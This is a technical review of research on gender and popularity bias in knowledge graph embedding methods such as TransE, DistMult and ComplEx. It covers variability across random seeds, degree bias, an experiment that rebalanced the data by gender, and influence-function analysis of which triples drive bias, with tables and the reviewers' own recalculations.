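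The methods mostly agreed on answers that are common in the training data. For FB15k-237 queries that every run got right (excluding methods for which this was rare), the right answer had typically appeared 966 times with the same relation in training, compared with five times for queries that no run got right. If occupations follow this pattern, methods will agree about actors more often than about umpires.

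However, two methods can agree on which answers they get right and still differ in bias. If both fail to predict that a woman is a surgeon, one may have predicted "nurse" and the other "physicist". The study counts these as the same failure, although only the first fits a stereotype.

### Are averages over many people steadier?

A bias score usually summarises predictions for many people, so it could be stable even if the individual predictions are not. For example, if everyone had a 20% chance of being labelled an actor in each run, a person given that label in one run would have only a 20% chance of getting it again in the next. But if the predictions for different people varied independently, the share of 1,000 people labelled actors would hardly change between runs, because the individual changes would mostly cancel out.

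They are unlikely to be fully independent, since all the predictions use the same vectors for "actor" and for the occupation relation. If retraining moves the actor vector, it can gain or lose many people at once. We calculated how much the share of predicted actors would typically vary between runs (its standard deviation), with independent predictions and with a small correlation of 0.05 between any two people:

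| People in the group | Independent predictions | Correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 percentage points | 15 percentage points |
| 100 | 4 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 9 |

Even with this small correlation, going from 1,000 people to 10,000 makes almost no difference. The gap between men and women may still be steadier than either group's share. A change that affects both groups equally cancels when we subtract one share from the other, but a change along the direction that separates men from women would not.

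Under dot-product TransE, DistMult and ComplEx, the score-change measure of Fisher and colleagues has the same value for everyone in the graph, so averaging over people removes none of the noise from training. Only averaging over several training runs would help. "Male" and "female" appear in many triples, so their vectors are probably fairly stable, but the vector of an occupation with 20 holders may not be.

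### Bias scores across seeds

We found no study that measures how a knowledge graph embedding's bias scores change with the random seed. The closest evidence, from other kinds of models, is mixed.

The most encouraging results are for word embeddings. In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) trained two algorithms on three collections of text with 32 seeds each. They scored words, including hundreds of occupations, against 23 gendered pairs such as father and mother. For most pairs, the reliability of the scores across seeds was above 0.6, where 1 would mean that every run gave the same scores. Rare words had less reliable scores, but reliability fell below 0.5 in only 0.1% of cases across the full vocabulary, compared with 0.01% among 10,000 frequent words.

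Ordinary classifiers give more reason for concern. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained small neural networks 50 times to predict from US survey data whether people had high incomes. Overall performance was stable, but the gap in error rates between men and women varied widely. Predictions changed most for high-earning women, the smallest group in the data. Almost all the variation came from the order of the training examples rather than the starting values, whereas in knowledge graph embeddings the two had similar effects on the predictions. The gap also varied as much between later passes through the data in one run as between separate runs. If the same were true of embeddings, researchers could estimate the noise with little extra computation by saving several versions during a single run.

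*Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (Sasaki, 2025) comes closest to addressing this question. Sasaki trained classifiers to predict broad occupational groups for people in DBpedia, Wikidata and YAGO, another open knowledge graph, and repeated each experiment five times. With a standard network on DBpedia, the difference between Western and non-Western people in how often they received a prediction had about 13 times the variance of accuracy. Each repetition also split the people differently into training and test sets, and only about 3,300 people in DBpedia had both a nationality and an occupational group. Much of the variation may therefore come from the small test sets rather than from retraining.

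Sasaki also compared four network designs, several debiasing methods and three rules for when to stop training. Across the three knowledge graphs, the stopping rule accounted for 47% of the variation in this difference and the network design for only 4%. One of the rules explicitly favours fairer models, which probably inflates the 47%, and the four designs may be more alike than TransE and DistMult are. Still, the result shows that a detail of training can matter more than the architecture.

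Unreliable scores limit how well two methods can agree. Suppose the methods have identical biases, but each run adds independent random error. The expected correlation between one run of each method is then √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations between two runs of the same method. If both are 0.5, the expected correlation between the methods is also only 0.5. Das and colleagues found low overlaps for female occupations in the USA. Methods with identical biases could produce overlaps that low only if the correlation between runs were about 0.2, which would be very poor by the standards of word embeddings but is not impossible.

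Random error of this kind makes methods look less alike than they are, and it does not tend to push them towards the same answer. A disagreement between single runs is therefore weak evidence that two methods have different biases. Agreement well beyond chance, such as that between TransE and ComplEx on female occupations in FB3M, is harder to dismiss, because noise in either run would tend to reduce it.

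## Do skews unrelated to social groups also appear in every method?

Embeddings also pick up skews unrelated to social groups such as gender or nationality. A model may predict US dollars as the currency of every film budget, or the same well-studied genes for every disease. Researchers have tested for these skews in a wider range of methods than they have for social biases, including methods that use no embeddings, so the results are useful evidence of what makes methods agree.

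### Three kinds of easy answer

Rossi, Firmani and Merialdo (2021), in *Knowledge Graph Embeddings or Bias Graph Embeddings?*, defined three kinds of sample selection bias, which are unrealistic patterns caused by how people choose the facts in a dataset. Each kind makes certain test facts easy to guess. The table shows the share of test predictions affected in three datasets. The third, YAGO3-10, is a sample of YAGO.

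| Kind of bias | Condition | Example | FB15k | FB15k-237 | YAGO3-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1: one dominant answer | Over 75% of the relation's training facts have this tail | (Barack Obama, gender, male), if nearly everyone in the graph is male | 2.5% | 4.4% | 2.8% |
| Type 2: a default among several answers | Over half of the heads with this relation have this tail, perhaps with others | (Cristiano Ronaldo, language, English), if most people also speak English | 8.0% | 5.5% | 0.1% |
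| Type 3: an overlapping relation | Another relation links the same pair in training, and over half of its uses coincide with this one | (TV programme, producer, person), if the graph lists the same person as creator | 14.2% | 0% | 51.2% |
| Any of the three | | | 21.3% | 9.8% | 54.1% |

Two datasets drawn from WordNet, WN18 and WN18RR, had none of these biases. The high figure for YAGO3-10 comes mostly from two relations, "affiliated to" and "plays for", which are almost interchangeable there.

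The gender example is realistic, since the share of men in Wikidata is high enough for "male" to count as a dominant answer.

Film budgets are the clearest case of a model relying on a dominant answer. In FB15k-237, US dollars are the answer in 1,164 of the 1,210 training facts about budget currency and in 146 of the 151 test facts. The models always ranked the right currency first when it was the dollar and never when it was another one. Answering dollars every time is correct for 97% of the test facts, so a model that does this scores well on the usual accuracy measures.

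### Nine systems without the easy answers

Rossi and colleagues then removed the affected facts from the test sets, kept the training sets unchanged and recalculated the accuracy of nine systems. ComplEx and TuckER are tensor factorisation methods, TransE, CrossE and HAKE are geometric, and InteractE, CapsE and RSN are neural. AnyBURL learns explicit rules and has no embedding vectors. The table shows the share of queries with the right answer in first place (Hits@1) before and after the removal. We calculated the last two columns, the share of affected facts that each system got right, from the published figures.

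| System | FB15k | FB15k-237 | YAGO3-10 | Affected facts right, FB15k-237 | Affected facts right, YAGO3-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComplEx | 0.823 → 0.788 (−4%) | 0.272 → 0.205 (−25%) | 0.501 → 0.186 (−63%) | 89% | 77% |
| TuckER | 0.729 → 0.689 (−5%) | 0.259 → 0.191 (−26%) | 0.466 → 0.158 (−66%) | 88% | 73% |
| TransE | 0.494 → 0.438 (−11%) | 0.217 → 0.153 (−30%) | 0.406 → 0.083 (−79%) | 80% | 68% |
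| CrossE | 0.601 → 0.561 (−7%) | 0.212 → 0.145 (−32%) | 0.331 → 0.093 (−72%) | 83% | 53% |
| HAKE | 0.745 → 0.708 (−5%) | 0.249 → 0.189 (−24%) | 0.463 → 0.161 (−65%) | 80% | 72% |
| InteractE | 0.726 → 0.677 (−7%) | 0.263 → 0.197 (−25%) | 0.466 → 0.165 (−65%) | 87% | 72% |
| CapsE | 0.019 → 0.007 (−66%) | 0.073 → 0.028 (−62%) | 0 → 0 | 49% | 0% |
| RSN | 0.723 → 0.674 (−7%) | 0.198 → 0.130 (−35%) | 0.427 → 0.118 (−72%) | 82% | 69% |
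| AnyBURL | 0.815 → 0.782 (−4%) | 0.269 → 0.201 (−25%) | 0.492 → 0.169 (−66%) | 89% | 77% |

The paper lists RSN's starting value on YAGO3-10 as 0.492, the same as AnyBURL's, but the other RSN figures imply about 0.427, which we use here. CapsE probably scores so low because many of its scores are tied, and every tie counts against it here.

Every system except CapsE got at least 80% of the affected FB15k-237 facts right, but only 13% to 21% of the rest. But the percentage fall is a poor measure of how strongly a system has learned a skew. TransE falls further than ComplEx on FB15k-237, even though it gets fewer of the affected facts right, because it does worse on the remaining facts.

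Rossi and colleagues conclude that the problem is "not rooted in the technique used to learn the facts" but in the data sources, because neural and rule-based systems are equally vulnerable. Including the rule-based system AnyBURL makes this argument stronger than comparing only embedding methods would, since compressing facts into vectors cannot explain AnyBURL's results. But the agreement follows partly from how the biases are defined. The definitions select facts that anyone could guess from simple counts in the training data, so any competent system should do well on them. The affected test facts are also true, so getting them right isn't an error in itself. The failure on other currencies is stronger evidence of a harmful skew, but it involves only five test facts.

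### Popular entities

Popularity bias, also called degree bias, affects many more predictions. An entity's degree is the number of triples it appears in. *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Moon, Kang and Ko, 2026) reports an average degree of about 37 and a maximum of 7,614 in the FB15k-237 training set. Models predict high-degree entities more accurately, but also too often.

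In *Toward Degree Bias in Embedding-Based Knowledge Graph Completion*, Shomer, Jin and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on accuracy for ConvE and TuckER. Accuracy depended most on how many training triples had the same relation and tail as the test fact. For (person, occupation, umpire), this is the number of people the graph lists as umpires. The table shows the MRR on FB15k-237 with ordinary training and with over-sampling, which repeats the triples of rare relation-tail pairs during training.

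| Training triples with the same relation and tail | ConvE | ConvE, over-sampling | TuckER | TuckER, over-sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.073 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.123 |
| 1–9 | 0.124 | 0.125 | 0.147 | 0.143 |
| 10–49 | 0.350 | 0.330 | 0.385 | 0.368 |
| 50 or more | 0.710 | 0.688 | 0.714 | 0.705 |

Part of this gap is unavoidable. A model with little information about a person should guess a common occupation before a rare one, so it will be right more often about the common one.

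Biomedical studies show that models also over-predict well-connected entities. In *Implications of Topological Imbalance for Representation Learning on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, Bonner, Kirik and colleagues (2021) used Hetionet, a graph of about 47,000 genes, diseases, drugs and other entities, to predict which genes are associated with a disease. Well-connected genes ranked high whatever the disease, and the trend was the same for TransE, TransH, DistMult, ComplEx and RotatE. Sardina and colleagues report that this held for all 137 diseases tested. Some well-connected genes with no recorded link to a disease ranked above poorly connected genes whose link to it was in the training data.

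*The Role of Graph Topology* (Cattaneo, Bonner and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to five biomedical graphs and FB15k-237, using TransE, DistMult, RotatE and TripleRE. Accuracy rose strongly with the number of links into the right answer. It fell with the number of links out of the head, probably because a head with many recorded answers also has many missing ones, which the test wrongly counts as mistakes when a model predicts them. Entities with many incoming links also appeared more often among the wrong answers in the top 100.

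Popularity can affect measures of social bias in opposite ways. Suppose 40% of the men and 20% of the women in a graph are actors, and a model predicts "actor" for everyone. The demographic parity distance is zero because both groups receive the same predictions, but the model is right twice as often for men.

### How training contributes

Popular entities have an advantage in training because their vectors take part in more updates. Jiang and Chen (2025), in *A Mechanistic Study on the Impact of Entity Degree Distribution*, tested this on a version of FB15k-237. They checked whether an entity's vector was closer to entities with similar links than to entities with dissimilar ones. Their quality index is

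Q = 1 − (average distance to similar entities ÷ average distance to dissimilar entities).

It averaged 0.535 for high-degree entities and 0.166 for low-degree ones. This means that similar entities were about 47% as far away as dissimilar ones for high-degree entities, and 83% as far for low-degree ones. The vectors of low-degree entities therefore carry much less information about which entities they resemble.

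The over-sampling results show that more frequent updates alone do not solve the problem. Shomer and colleagues did better by creating artificial triples that blend a rare pair with other facts about the same tail, but the MRR for pairs with one to nine training triples still reached only 0.139 for ConvE and 0.156 for TuckER. *Towards Improving Long-Tail Entity Predictions in Temporal Knowledge Graphs* (2025) proposes over-sampling rare entities in graphs with dated facts. The accuracy gap probably comes more from a lack of facts than from a lack of updates.

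The choice of corrupted triples can matter more for over-prediction. If a researcher draws 16 random corrupted triples for each of the 272,115 training triples in FB15k-237, each entity is used as a replacement about 300 times per pass through the data, by our calculation. An entity with five true triples then appears 60 times as often in corrupted triples as in true ones, while the entity with 7,614 true triples appears about 25 times as often in true ones. Training therefore mostly lowers the rare entity's scores and raises the popular one's.

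Kamigaito and Hayashi (2021), in *Unified Interpretation of Softmax Cross-Entropy and Negative Sampling*, worked out what the model would learn if it fitted the training objective perfectly. For the usual logistic loss, the score becomes

s(h, r, t) = log [p(t | h, r) ÷ (k n(t))],

where p(t | h, r) is how often t is the right answer in the data, k is the number of negatives per true triple and n(t) is the chance of drawing t as a negative. With uniform negatives, n(t) is the same for every entity, so the scores preserve the frequencies in the data. If common entities serve as negatives more often, the formula discounts them.

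Suppose the data gives "actor" a probability of 0.8 and "umpire" 0.2 for some query. With uniform negatives, the model learns these probabilities and predicts "actor". If "actor" is 16 times as likely as "umpire" to be drawn as a negative, the weights become 0.8/16 = 0.05 for "actor" and 0.2 for "umpire". Rescaled to sum to 1, these give "actor" a probability of 0.2 and "umpire" 0.8, so the model predicts "umpire" even though the facts and the score function are the same.

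In the biomedical comparisons, Bonner and colleagues trained all five of their methods, and Cattaneo and colleagues all four of theirs, with Sun and colleagues' version of the negative sampling loss, which gives more weight to plausible negatives. According to Kamigaito and Hayashi, this version approximately mixes the data's frequencies with a uniform distribution, so popular answers are less dominant but still favored. The methods' shared preference for popular genes could therefore depend on this training choice as well as on the data.

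The training choice is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Sardina and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Kotnis and colleagues tested four embedding methods with six ways of drawing negatives. Rare relations were generally harder to learn whichever way the negatives were drawn. Sardina and colleagues also describe a 2024 study in which Zietz and colleagues predicted links in Hetionet, one relation at a time, with high accuracy from simple features such as degree. Popularity in the data therefore helps predict links, and the training procedure affects how much it influences the predictions.

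### Where the methods differ

In June 2026, Moon and colleagues tested four embedding methods and two rule-based ones for popularity bias, using each method's official code and its own loss function. They recalculated accuracy with less weight on popular entities and relations. An earlier version of the measure, from *How Sharp and Bias-Robust is a Model?* (Moon and Ko, 2025), weights each test query by roughly 1/dᵝ, where d is the degree of the missing entity. With β at 0.5, a query whose missing entity has 100 training triples counts a tenth as much as one whose missing entity has a single triple. The table shows how far we calculated that accuracy fell between equal weights (β = 0) and a strong correction (β = 0.8). UMLS is a small medical graph.

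| Method | FB15k-237 | WN18RR | YAGO3-10 | UMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotatE | 74% | 74% | 83% | 33% |
| ComplEx | 74% | 78% | 82% | 9% |
| HousE | 76% | 72% | 93% | 30% |
| TuckER | 72% | 83% | 83% | 28% |
| pLogicNet (rules) | 66% | 73% | 81% | 27% |
| RNNLogic (rules) | 73% | 83% | ran out of memory | 34% |

Every method loses accuracy on all four graphs, with losses of at least 66% on the three larger ones. No method is consistently the most affected. HousE has the smallest loss on WN18RR and the largest on YAGO3-10, while ComplEx stands out only on UMLS. The differences still change which method looks best. On FB15k-237, TuckER leads with equal weights and pLogicNet leads with the strong correction.

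This agreement is more convincing than the agreement in the biomedical studies because the methods use a variety of loss functions, but it does not rule out a shared cause in training. Kamigaito and Hayashi prove that softmax cross-entropy, a loss that compares all candidates at once, has the same ideal solution as training with uniformly sampled negatives. Two methods can therefore use different losses and still learn to reproduce the same frequencies.

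Larger differences appear when a score function cannot represent a pattern. Many test facts in WN18RR have symmetric relations, so the answer can be inferred when the training data contains the reverse fact. When Rossi and colleagues removed the symmetric facts, Hits@1 fell from 0.443 to 0.161 for ComplEx and from 0.458 to 0.184 for AnyBURL, but rose from 0.028 to 0.042 for TransE. TransE can handle a symmetric relation only by making the relation's shift close to zero. The head itself is then nearest to the predicted point, which probably pushes the right answer out of first place. Cattaneo and colleagues also found that TransE did poorly on symmetric facts even when the reverse fact was in the training data, while DistMult did better than average.

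The formula does not always predict a method's skews, however. DistMult cannot represent chains of relations, yet Cattaneo and colleagues found that it, like the other methods, was more accurate when a two-step path connected the head and tail, especially for entities with few links. They also trained each method on Hetionet and on PharMeBINet, a larger graph that contains it, and tested both versions on the same facts. The extra data generally made predictions worse, but with vectors of equal length, accuracy fell only slightly for DistMult and more for the distance-based methods.

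## Does the bias change when the data changes and the method stays the same?

Most of the comparisons so far applied different methods to the same data. Another test is to change the data and retrain the same method. If a skew comes from the data, correcting the data should reduce it under every method.

Comparing countries is a rough version of this test. Das and Soni trained each method separately on data from 21 places and found that the biased occupations varied widely between them. For example, linguist, engineer and economist leaned towards men in France, Germany and Spain, while film actor was neutral in Brazil, Canada and several other countries. But national graphs differ in size and in many other ways, so we can't tell which difference caused the variation.

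For each method, Das and colleagues used one embedding for all 13 places they compared. Their comparison therefore doesn't test whether the bias changes with the training data, although they present it as an audit of the choice of training data.

### Adding women to two graphs

Radstok, Chekol and Schäfer (2021), in *Are knowledge graph embedding models biased, or is it the data*, ran a more controlled experiment. They trained TransE and DistMult on Wikidata12k and DBpedia15k, small samples of Wikidata and DBpedia. They then added women from the full graphs to bring the five most common occupations closer to balance, and retrained both methods. They argue that the data causes the bias and that experts should correct it in the data.

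To choose the new women, they first collected all the women with the right occupations, then picked those whose facts used the most relations already in the sample. Finally, they selected those whose facts pointed to entities already in the sample, to avoid adding entities that would occur only with women. Wikidata12k went from 717 women to 3,610 and kept its 4,905 men. For DBpedia15k they also removed some men, which left 5,916 men and 5,917 women.

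They tested each embedding by taking the 100 people it ranked as most likely to have a given occupation and counting the women. Neither sample recorded gender reliably, so they looked it up in Wikidata. They do not say whether they also added gender triples to the training graphs. If they did not, the embeddings could separate men from women only through other facts, such as the teams people played for.

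Their rule for telling model bias from data bias compares the share of women in the predictions with the share in the data. If one gender is consistently over-represented in the predictions, the model is biased against the other. If this happens only with the original data, the model reflects its data. If it also happens with the balanced data, either the model is inherently biased or it has learned a bias in the data that the gender counts don't capture. So the rule can point to the data as the source of a bias, but it can't establish that the model is the source.

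The table shows the percentage of women for each occupation.

| Occupation | Original data | TransE, original | DistMult, original | Balanced data | TransE, balanced | DistMult, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wikidata12k** | | | | | | |
| Politician | 13.4 | 20.0 | 17.0 | 33.9 | 47.0 | 49.0 |
| Writer | 24.8 | 25.3 | 28.0 | 34.7 | 74.7 | 61.0 |
| Actor | 57.1 | 61.6 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
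| Football player | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 49.5 | 91.9 | 50.0 |
| Physicist | 1.8 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 26.5 | 44.0 | 58.0 |
| **DBpedia15k** | | | | | | |
| Office holder | 9.1 | 15.0 | 13.0 | 54.2 | 83.8 | 53.0 |
| Athlete | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 57.1 | 45.0 | 22.0 |
| Royalty | 29.2 | 40.0 | 32.0 | 55.8 | 74.7 | 61.0 |
| Sports manager | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.2 | 15.0 | 12.0 |
| Scientist | 2.7 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 53.6 | 67.7 | 49.0 |

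We take the figures for politicians under TransE from Radstok and colleagues' results table. Their introduction gives different figures, 12.4% women and 83.6% men, which do not add up to 100%.

### Separating the effects of data and method

With two methods and two versions of each graph, we can calculate how much the predictions changed with the data, how much they changed with the method, and whether one effect depended on the other. The next two tables show the share of women among all predictions for the five occupations. We calculated the differences ourselves, in percentage points.

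| Wikidata12k | Original data | Balanced data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 22.1% | 64.8% | +42.7 |
| DistMult | 20.2% | 56.2% | +36.0 |
| TransE minus DistMult | 1.9 | 8.6 | 6.7 |

| DBpedia15k | Original data | Balanced data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 12.0% | 57.1% | +45.1 |
| DistMult | 9.8% | 39.4% | +29.6 |
| TransE minus DistMult | 2.2 | 17.7 | 15.5 |

Changing the data raised the share of women by an average of 39.4 points on Wikidata12k and 37.4 on DBpedia15k across the two methods. Using TransE instead of DistMult raised it by an average of 5.2 and 10.0 points, respectively, across the two versions of the data. The bottom right number in each table is the interaction, which is how much the effect of the data depended on the method. On both graphs, the interaction is larger than the average effect of the method.

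The data clearly matters a lot here. But we can't infer much about other cases from the ratio of the data's effect to the method's, because Radstok and colleagues chose how much to change the data. If they had added a tenth as many women, the data's effect would probably have been much smaller. The method's effect also depends on which two methods they compared.

The interaction could partly come from comparing shares, since shares near zero leave little room for methods to differ. Odds are less sensitive to this. Balancing multiplied the odds that a predicted person was a woman by 6.5 under TransE and 5.1 under DistMult on Wikidata12k, and by 9.8 under TransE and 6.0 under DistMult on DBpedia15k. The methods still respond differently when measured in odds, but the difference is smaller than in shares.

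The overall share of women in the data is a poor baseline for the predictions because the two have different mixes of occupations. In the original Wikidata12k, that share is 9.0%, but footballers make up 57% of the people counted and only a fifth of the predictions. Giving every occupation equal weight raises the share to 19.6%, close to the 22.1% and 20.2% in the predictions. In the balanced version, the equally weighted share is 40.3%, well below the 64.8% and 56.2% predicted. On DBpedia15k, balancing raises the equally weighted share from 8.3% to 47.0%, which is between the two methods' predictions.

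### Different answers from the same balanced data

The methods differ most clearly on footballers. Women make up 49.5% of footballers in the balanced Wikidata12k, 50.0% in DistMult's predictions and 91.9% in TransE's. For office holders, the share of women is 54.2% in the data, 53.0% with DistMult and 83.8% with TransE. But TransE is closer to the data for athletes, with 45.0% women against 57.1% in the data and 22.0% with DistMult.

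Across all ten occupations, the two methods differ by an average of 3 points on the original data and 16 on the balanced data. One reason may be that the methods have little room to differ when the data is very skewed. The original DBpedia15k has 225 male sports managers and no female ones, so any method that ranks recorded managers highly will produce a list of men.

This matters even more if the lists include people whose occupation was in the training data. Radstok and colleagues do not say whether they do. The original Wikidata12k results include 108 male physicists and two female ones. Any list of 100 drawn from them must have at least 98 men, and TransE's has exactly 98. DistMult's list has five women, so at least three of them are not among the recorded physicists. The two methods may therefore agree on the original data mainly because both reproduce the same training facts.

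Radstok and colleagues' rule counts an excess of either gender as bias, so their results do not clearly rule out bias from the models. Women are over-represented in 15 of the 20 comparisons on the original data and in 15 of the 20 on the balanced data, and the excess grew after balancing. Radstok and colleagues take the excess of women as a sign that the models are less biased than the data. Kraft and Usbeck instead counted the excess in the TransE results as bias, and concluded that balancing had made the model less accurate and less fair.

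### Could the differences be chance?

Radstok and colleagues think the larger gaps after balancing are probably due to variance, because the models have more people to choose from. They add that the gaps are smaller with DistMult, which they describe as more expressive and so better able to model the data.

Chance gaps should indeed be somewhat larger when a group is close to half women. If a model drew 100 people at random from an occupation with 1% women, it would usually pick none, one or two. With 50% women, a gap of four or five points would be common. We calculated the average gap that such random draws would produce and compared it with the actual gaps, ignoring their direction:

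| Graph | Expected from random draws | TransE | DistMult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata12k, original | 2.4 points | 2.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Wikidata12k, balanced | 3.8 | 24.6 | 15.9 |
| DBpedia15k, original | 1.6 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| DBpedia15k, balanced | 3.7 | 15.1 | 9.6 |

Random draws could explain most of the gaps in the original data but only a small part of those in the balanced data.

Retraining with a new seed could also move dozens of women into or out of a top 100 together. Radstok and colleagues report no repeat runs, so a second run might not reproduce the 91.9% for TransE. TransE over-predicts women in nine of the ten balanced occupations, which gives some reason to doubt that chance explains everything. But the five occupations in each graph share one training run, so the ten results are not independent.

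A top 100 also magnifies small differences in average score. Suppose the 2,882 footballers are half men and half women, and each group's scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread. If the average woman scored half a standard deviation above the average man, women would make up about 76% of the top 100. With a difference of one standard deviation, they would make up about 92%, roughly TransE's result. The two methods could therefore differ much less in how they score typical footballers than the lists suggest.

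### What else changed with the gender balance

Balancing also changed the size and structure of the graphs. The number of triples in Wikidata12k rose by about a third. The average number of facts with a woman as the head rose from 3.49 to 4.74, compared with 5.41 for men, so the added women had more facts on average than the women already in the graph. By our count, about four in five of the women added to the five occupations were footballers.

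The selection steps may also have made the new women unusually easy to predict. Their facts fitted the existing graph well, while women linked to less common entities, perhaps including women's clubs, were less likely to qualify. If a typical set of facts gives a person a high score for "footballer", these women could fill the top of the list even with equal numbers of men and women. Counting men and women would not reveal this skew in the data.

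DBpedia15k also changed in other ways. It gained 8,743 entities but only 4,830 women, so nearly half of the new entities must be something other than women, despite the rule to use entities already in the graph. The number of triples per entity fell from 5.0 to 3.5, so there was less information about each entity on average, which could affect TransE and DistMult differently.

A useful control would be to add the same number of men, chosen by the same three steps, and retrain. If TransE then over-predicted the new men, how the people were selected would be a better explanation than gender. Radstok and colleagues conclude that balancing improves the models' predictions overall, but they don't report the usual accuracy scores, MRR and Hits@K, which would help in judging that claim.

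### Why synthetic women did not work

Before adding real women, Radstok and colleagues tried to create artificial ones with SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique. SMOTE takes an example from a small group, finds a similar example in the same group, and puts a new one at a random point on the line between them:

x′ = x + δ(y − x),

where x and y are the two examples and δ is a random number between 0 and 1.

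This is difficult in graphs because a new point of this kind has no links to the rest of the graph, as Zhao, Zhang and Wang (2021) point out in *GraphSMOTE*. Links also cannot be averaged like ordinary numbers, because two entities are either linked or not. Zhao, Zhang and Wang therefore interpolate between learned vectors and train an edge generator to predict links for the new points. The method outperformed the alternatives on three datasets, but the task was to classify entities in ordinary graphs, for example to detect bots in a social network. In a knowledge graph, the generator would also have to choose the relation for each link. If it learned from a skewed graph, it might well give the artificial women stereotypical facts.

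In a simpler approach, Radstok and colleagues first trained an embedding and divided people into ten groups by gender and occupation. They then used SMOTE to add synthetic points to each smaller group until it matched the largest, about 1,850 male footballers. The predictions remained unbalanced. Their explanation is that the new points fall between existing women, so they only crowd regions of the embedding that are already female.

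The score functions support this explanation. DistMult's score is linear in the person's vector, so an artificial woman's score for an occupation is a weighted average of the scores of the two women she was generated from. If the existing women rank below the men, the artificial women will too, however many are added. This limit doesn't apply to TransE, which scores by distance, because a point between two women can be closer to the target than either of them. But under both methods, SMOTE was applied after training, so the vectors for "footballer" and the occupation relation did not change. SMOTE also needs at least two examples to start from, and the original Wikidata12k had almost no female physicists.

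Blending examples during training can work better for other purposes. Shomer and colleagues found that adding blended triples raised the overall MRR in all six of their comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. Repeating rare triples lowered it in all six. They did not test either technique on gender bias, and extra triples for a rare occupation would not change its gender balance if most of its holders were men.

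### Tracing bias to single triples

Adding thousands of people at once does not reveal which facts cause a bias. In 2022, Du and colleagues estimated how much each triple in FB5M, a sample of Freebase, contributes to the gender bias of an occupation. They used only TransE, with squared distances. Their bias score is

B = average distance for women with the occupation − average distance for men with it,

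so a positive score means the occupation fits men better. Soldier scored 0.0865 and nurse −0.0977. The scores had a correlation of 0.67 with the gender make-up of occupations in US census data.

The obvious way to find a triple's contribution is to delete it, retrain and measure the bias again. One training run took about 40 minutes. By our estimate, FB5M has at least 15 million triples, so testing each of them on one graphics processor would take over a thousand years. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining:

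1. Train the embedding until the loss stops falling. At that point, the pulls of all the triples on the vectors cancel out.
2. Calculate the pull of one triple, which is the gradient of its loss, ∇L.
3. Estimate how far the vectors would move without that pull. This depends on how firmly the other triples hold them in place, which is described by the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. With n triples, the movement is roughly (1/n) H⁻¹∇L.
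4. Multiply the movement by the gradient of the bias score, ∇B. The estimated change in bias is (1/n) ∇B · H⁻¹∇L.

A small example shows how accurate the estimate is. The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4, which is also the number with the smallest average squared distance from them. If we remove the 10, the formula predicts that the mean falls by 1.5, to 2.5. It actually falls by 2, to 2, so the estimate has the right direction but somewhat understates the drop.

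The Hessian for millions of entities is too large to use directly. Du and colleagues worked out its average form for TransE and kept only the diagonal, which has one value per entity:

α = N − 2|G|/|E|,

where N is the number of times the entity occurs in triples, |G| the number of triples and |E| the number of entities. Since every triple mentions two entities, 2|G|/|E| is the average number of occurrences. Any entity with fewer than average therefore gets a negative value, which breaks an assumption of the method. Du and colleagues add a constant to correct this, but the estimates may be less reliable for people with few facts.

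### Which triples matter

Most of the influential triples state someone's occupation. For singers, occupation triples and their inverses made up 74% of the 1% of triples whose removal would most increase the score, and 78% of the 1% whose removal would most reduce it. Removing triples about women mostly made an occupation more male, and removing triples about men mostly made it more female. Triples about people with many links had little effect, probably because those people's vectors also depend on many other triples.

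Some of this follows from the way the score works, since it measures how well TransE fits the recorded occupations of men and women. If we delete the triple saying that a man is a singer, TransE is no longer trained to place him near "singer", and his distance probably increases. The average distance for men then rises and the occupation looks less male. That does not necessarily mean the model has become fairer to a woman whose occupation is missing. The effect on the score depends partly on whether it still includes the people whose triples were deleted, which Du and colleagues do not specify.

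They also used the technique to estimate the effect of switching one person's recorded gender while keeping everything else the same. For TransE, this gives nearly the same formula as the score-change measure of Fisher and colleagues, but divided by α, so gender has less effect on people with many other facts. The results matched common stereotypes, with engineer and lawyer leaning towards men and model and actor towards women. But the plain average of these individual effects had a correlation of only about 0.27 with the group score. The correlation rose to 0.50 when they averaged men and women separately. A skew between groups can therefore involve much more than the gender triples.

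### Removing and adding triples

To check the estimates, Du and colleagues removed between 500 and 5,000 of the most influential triples for an occupation and retrained TransE from scratch. The estimated and actual changes had a correlation above 0.95 for every occupation. This is partly expected, because each larger set contains the smaller ones, so both changes would usually grow together. The sizes of the changes match less well. For mathematicians, the estimated change reached about −0.17, while the actual score moved by roughly 0.05 at most.

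Still, removing influential triples substantially reduced the bias for mathematicians, singers and artists, while removing the same number at random hardly changed it. Even 5,000 triples are only about 0.03% of FB5M, so a small part of the data can strongly affect one occupation's score.

Adding triples had less consistent results. For each occupation, Du and colleagues created artificial people of the less common gender, enough to close half the gap in numbers, up to a limit of 10,000. Each had only two facts, a gender and the occupation. The scores after retraining were:

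| Occupation | Bias before | Bias after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architect | 0.0730 | 0.0432 | 41% |
| Physicist | 0.0216 | 0.0022 | 90% |
| Actor | −0.0767 | −0.0653 | 15% |
| Nurse | −0.0980 | −0.0916 | 7% |

The result for nurses is the most surprising. FB5M has 36 male nurses and 466 female ones, so the procedure adds 215 men and raises their share from 7% to 35%, but the bias falls by only 7%. If the gender ratio were the main cause, we would expect a much larger change. The remaining bias could come from other facts about real nurses, from how TransE uses those facts, or from the artificial men having too few facts to resemble real people.

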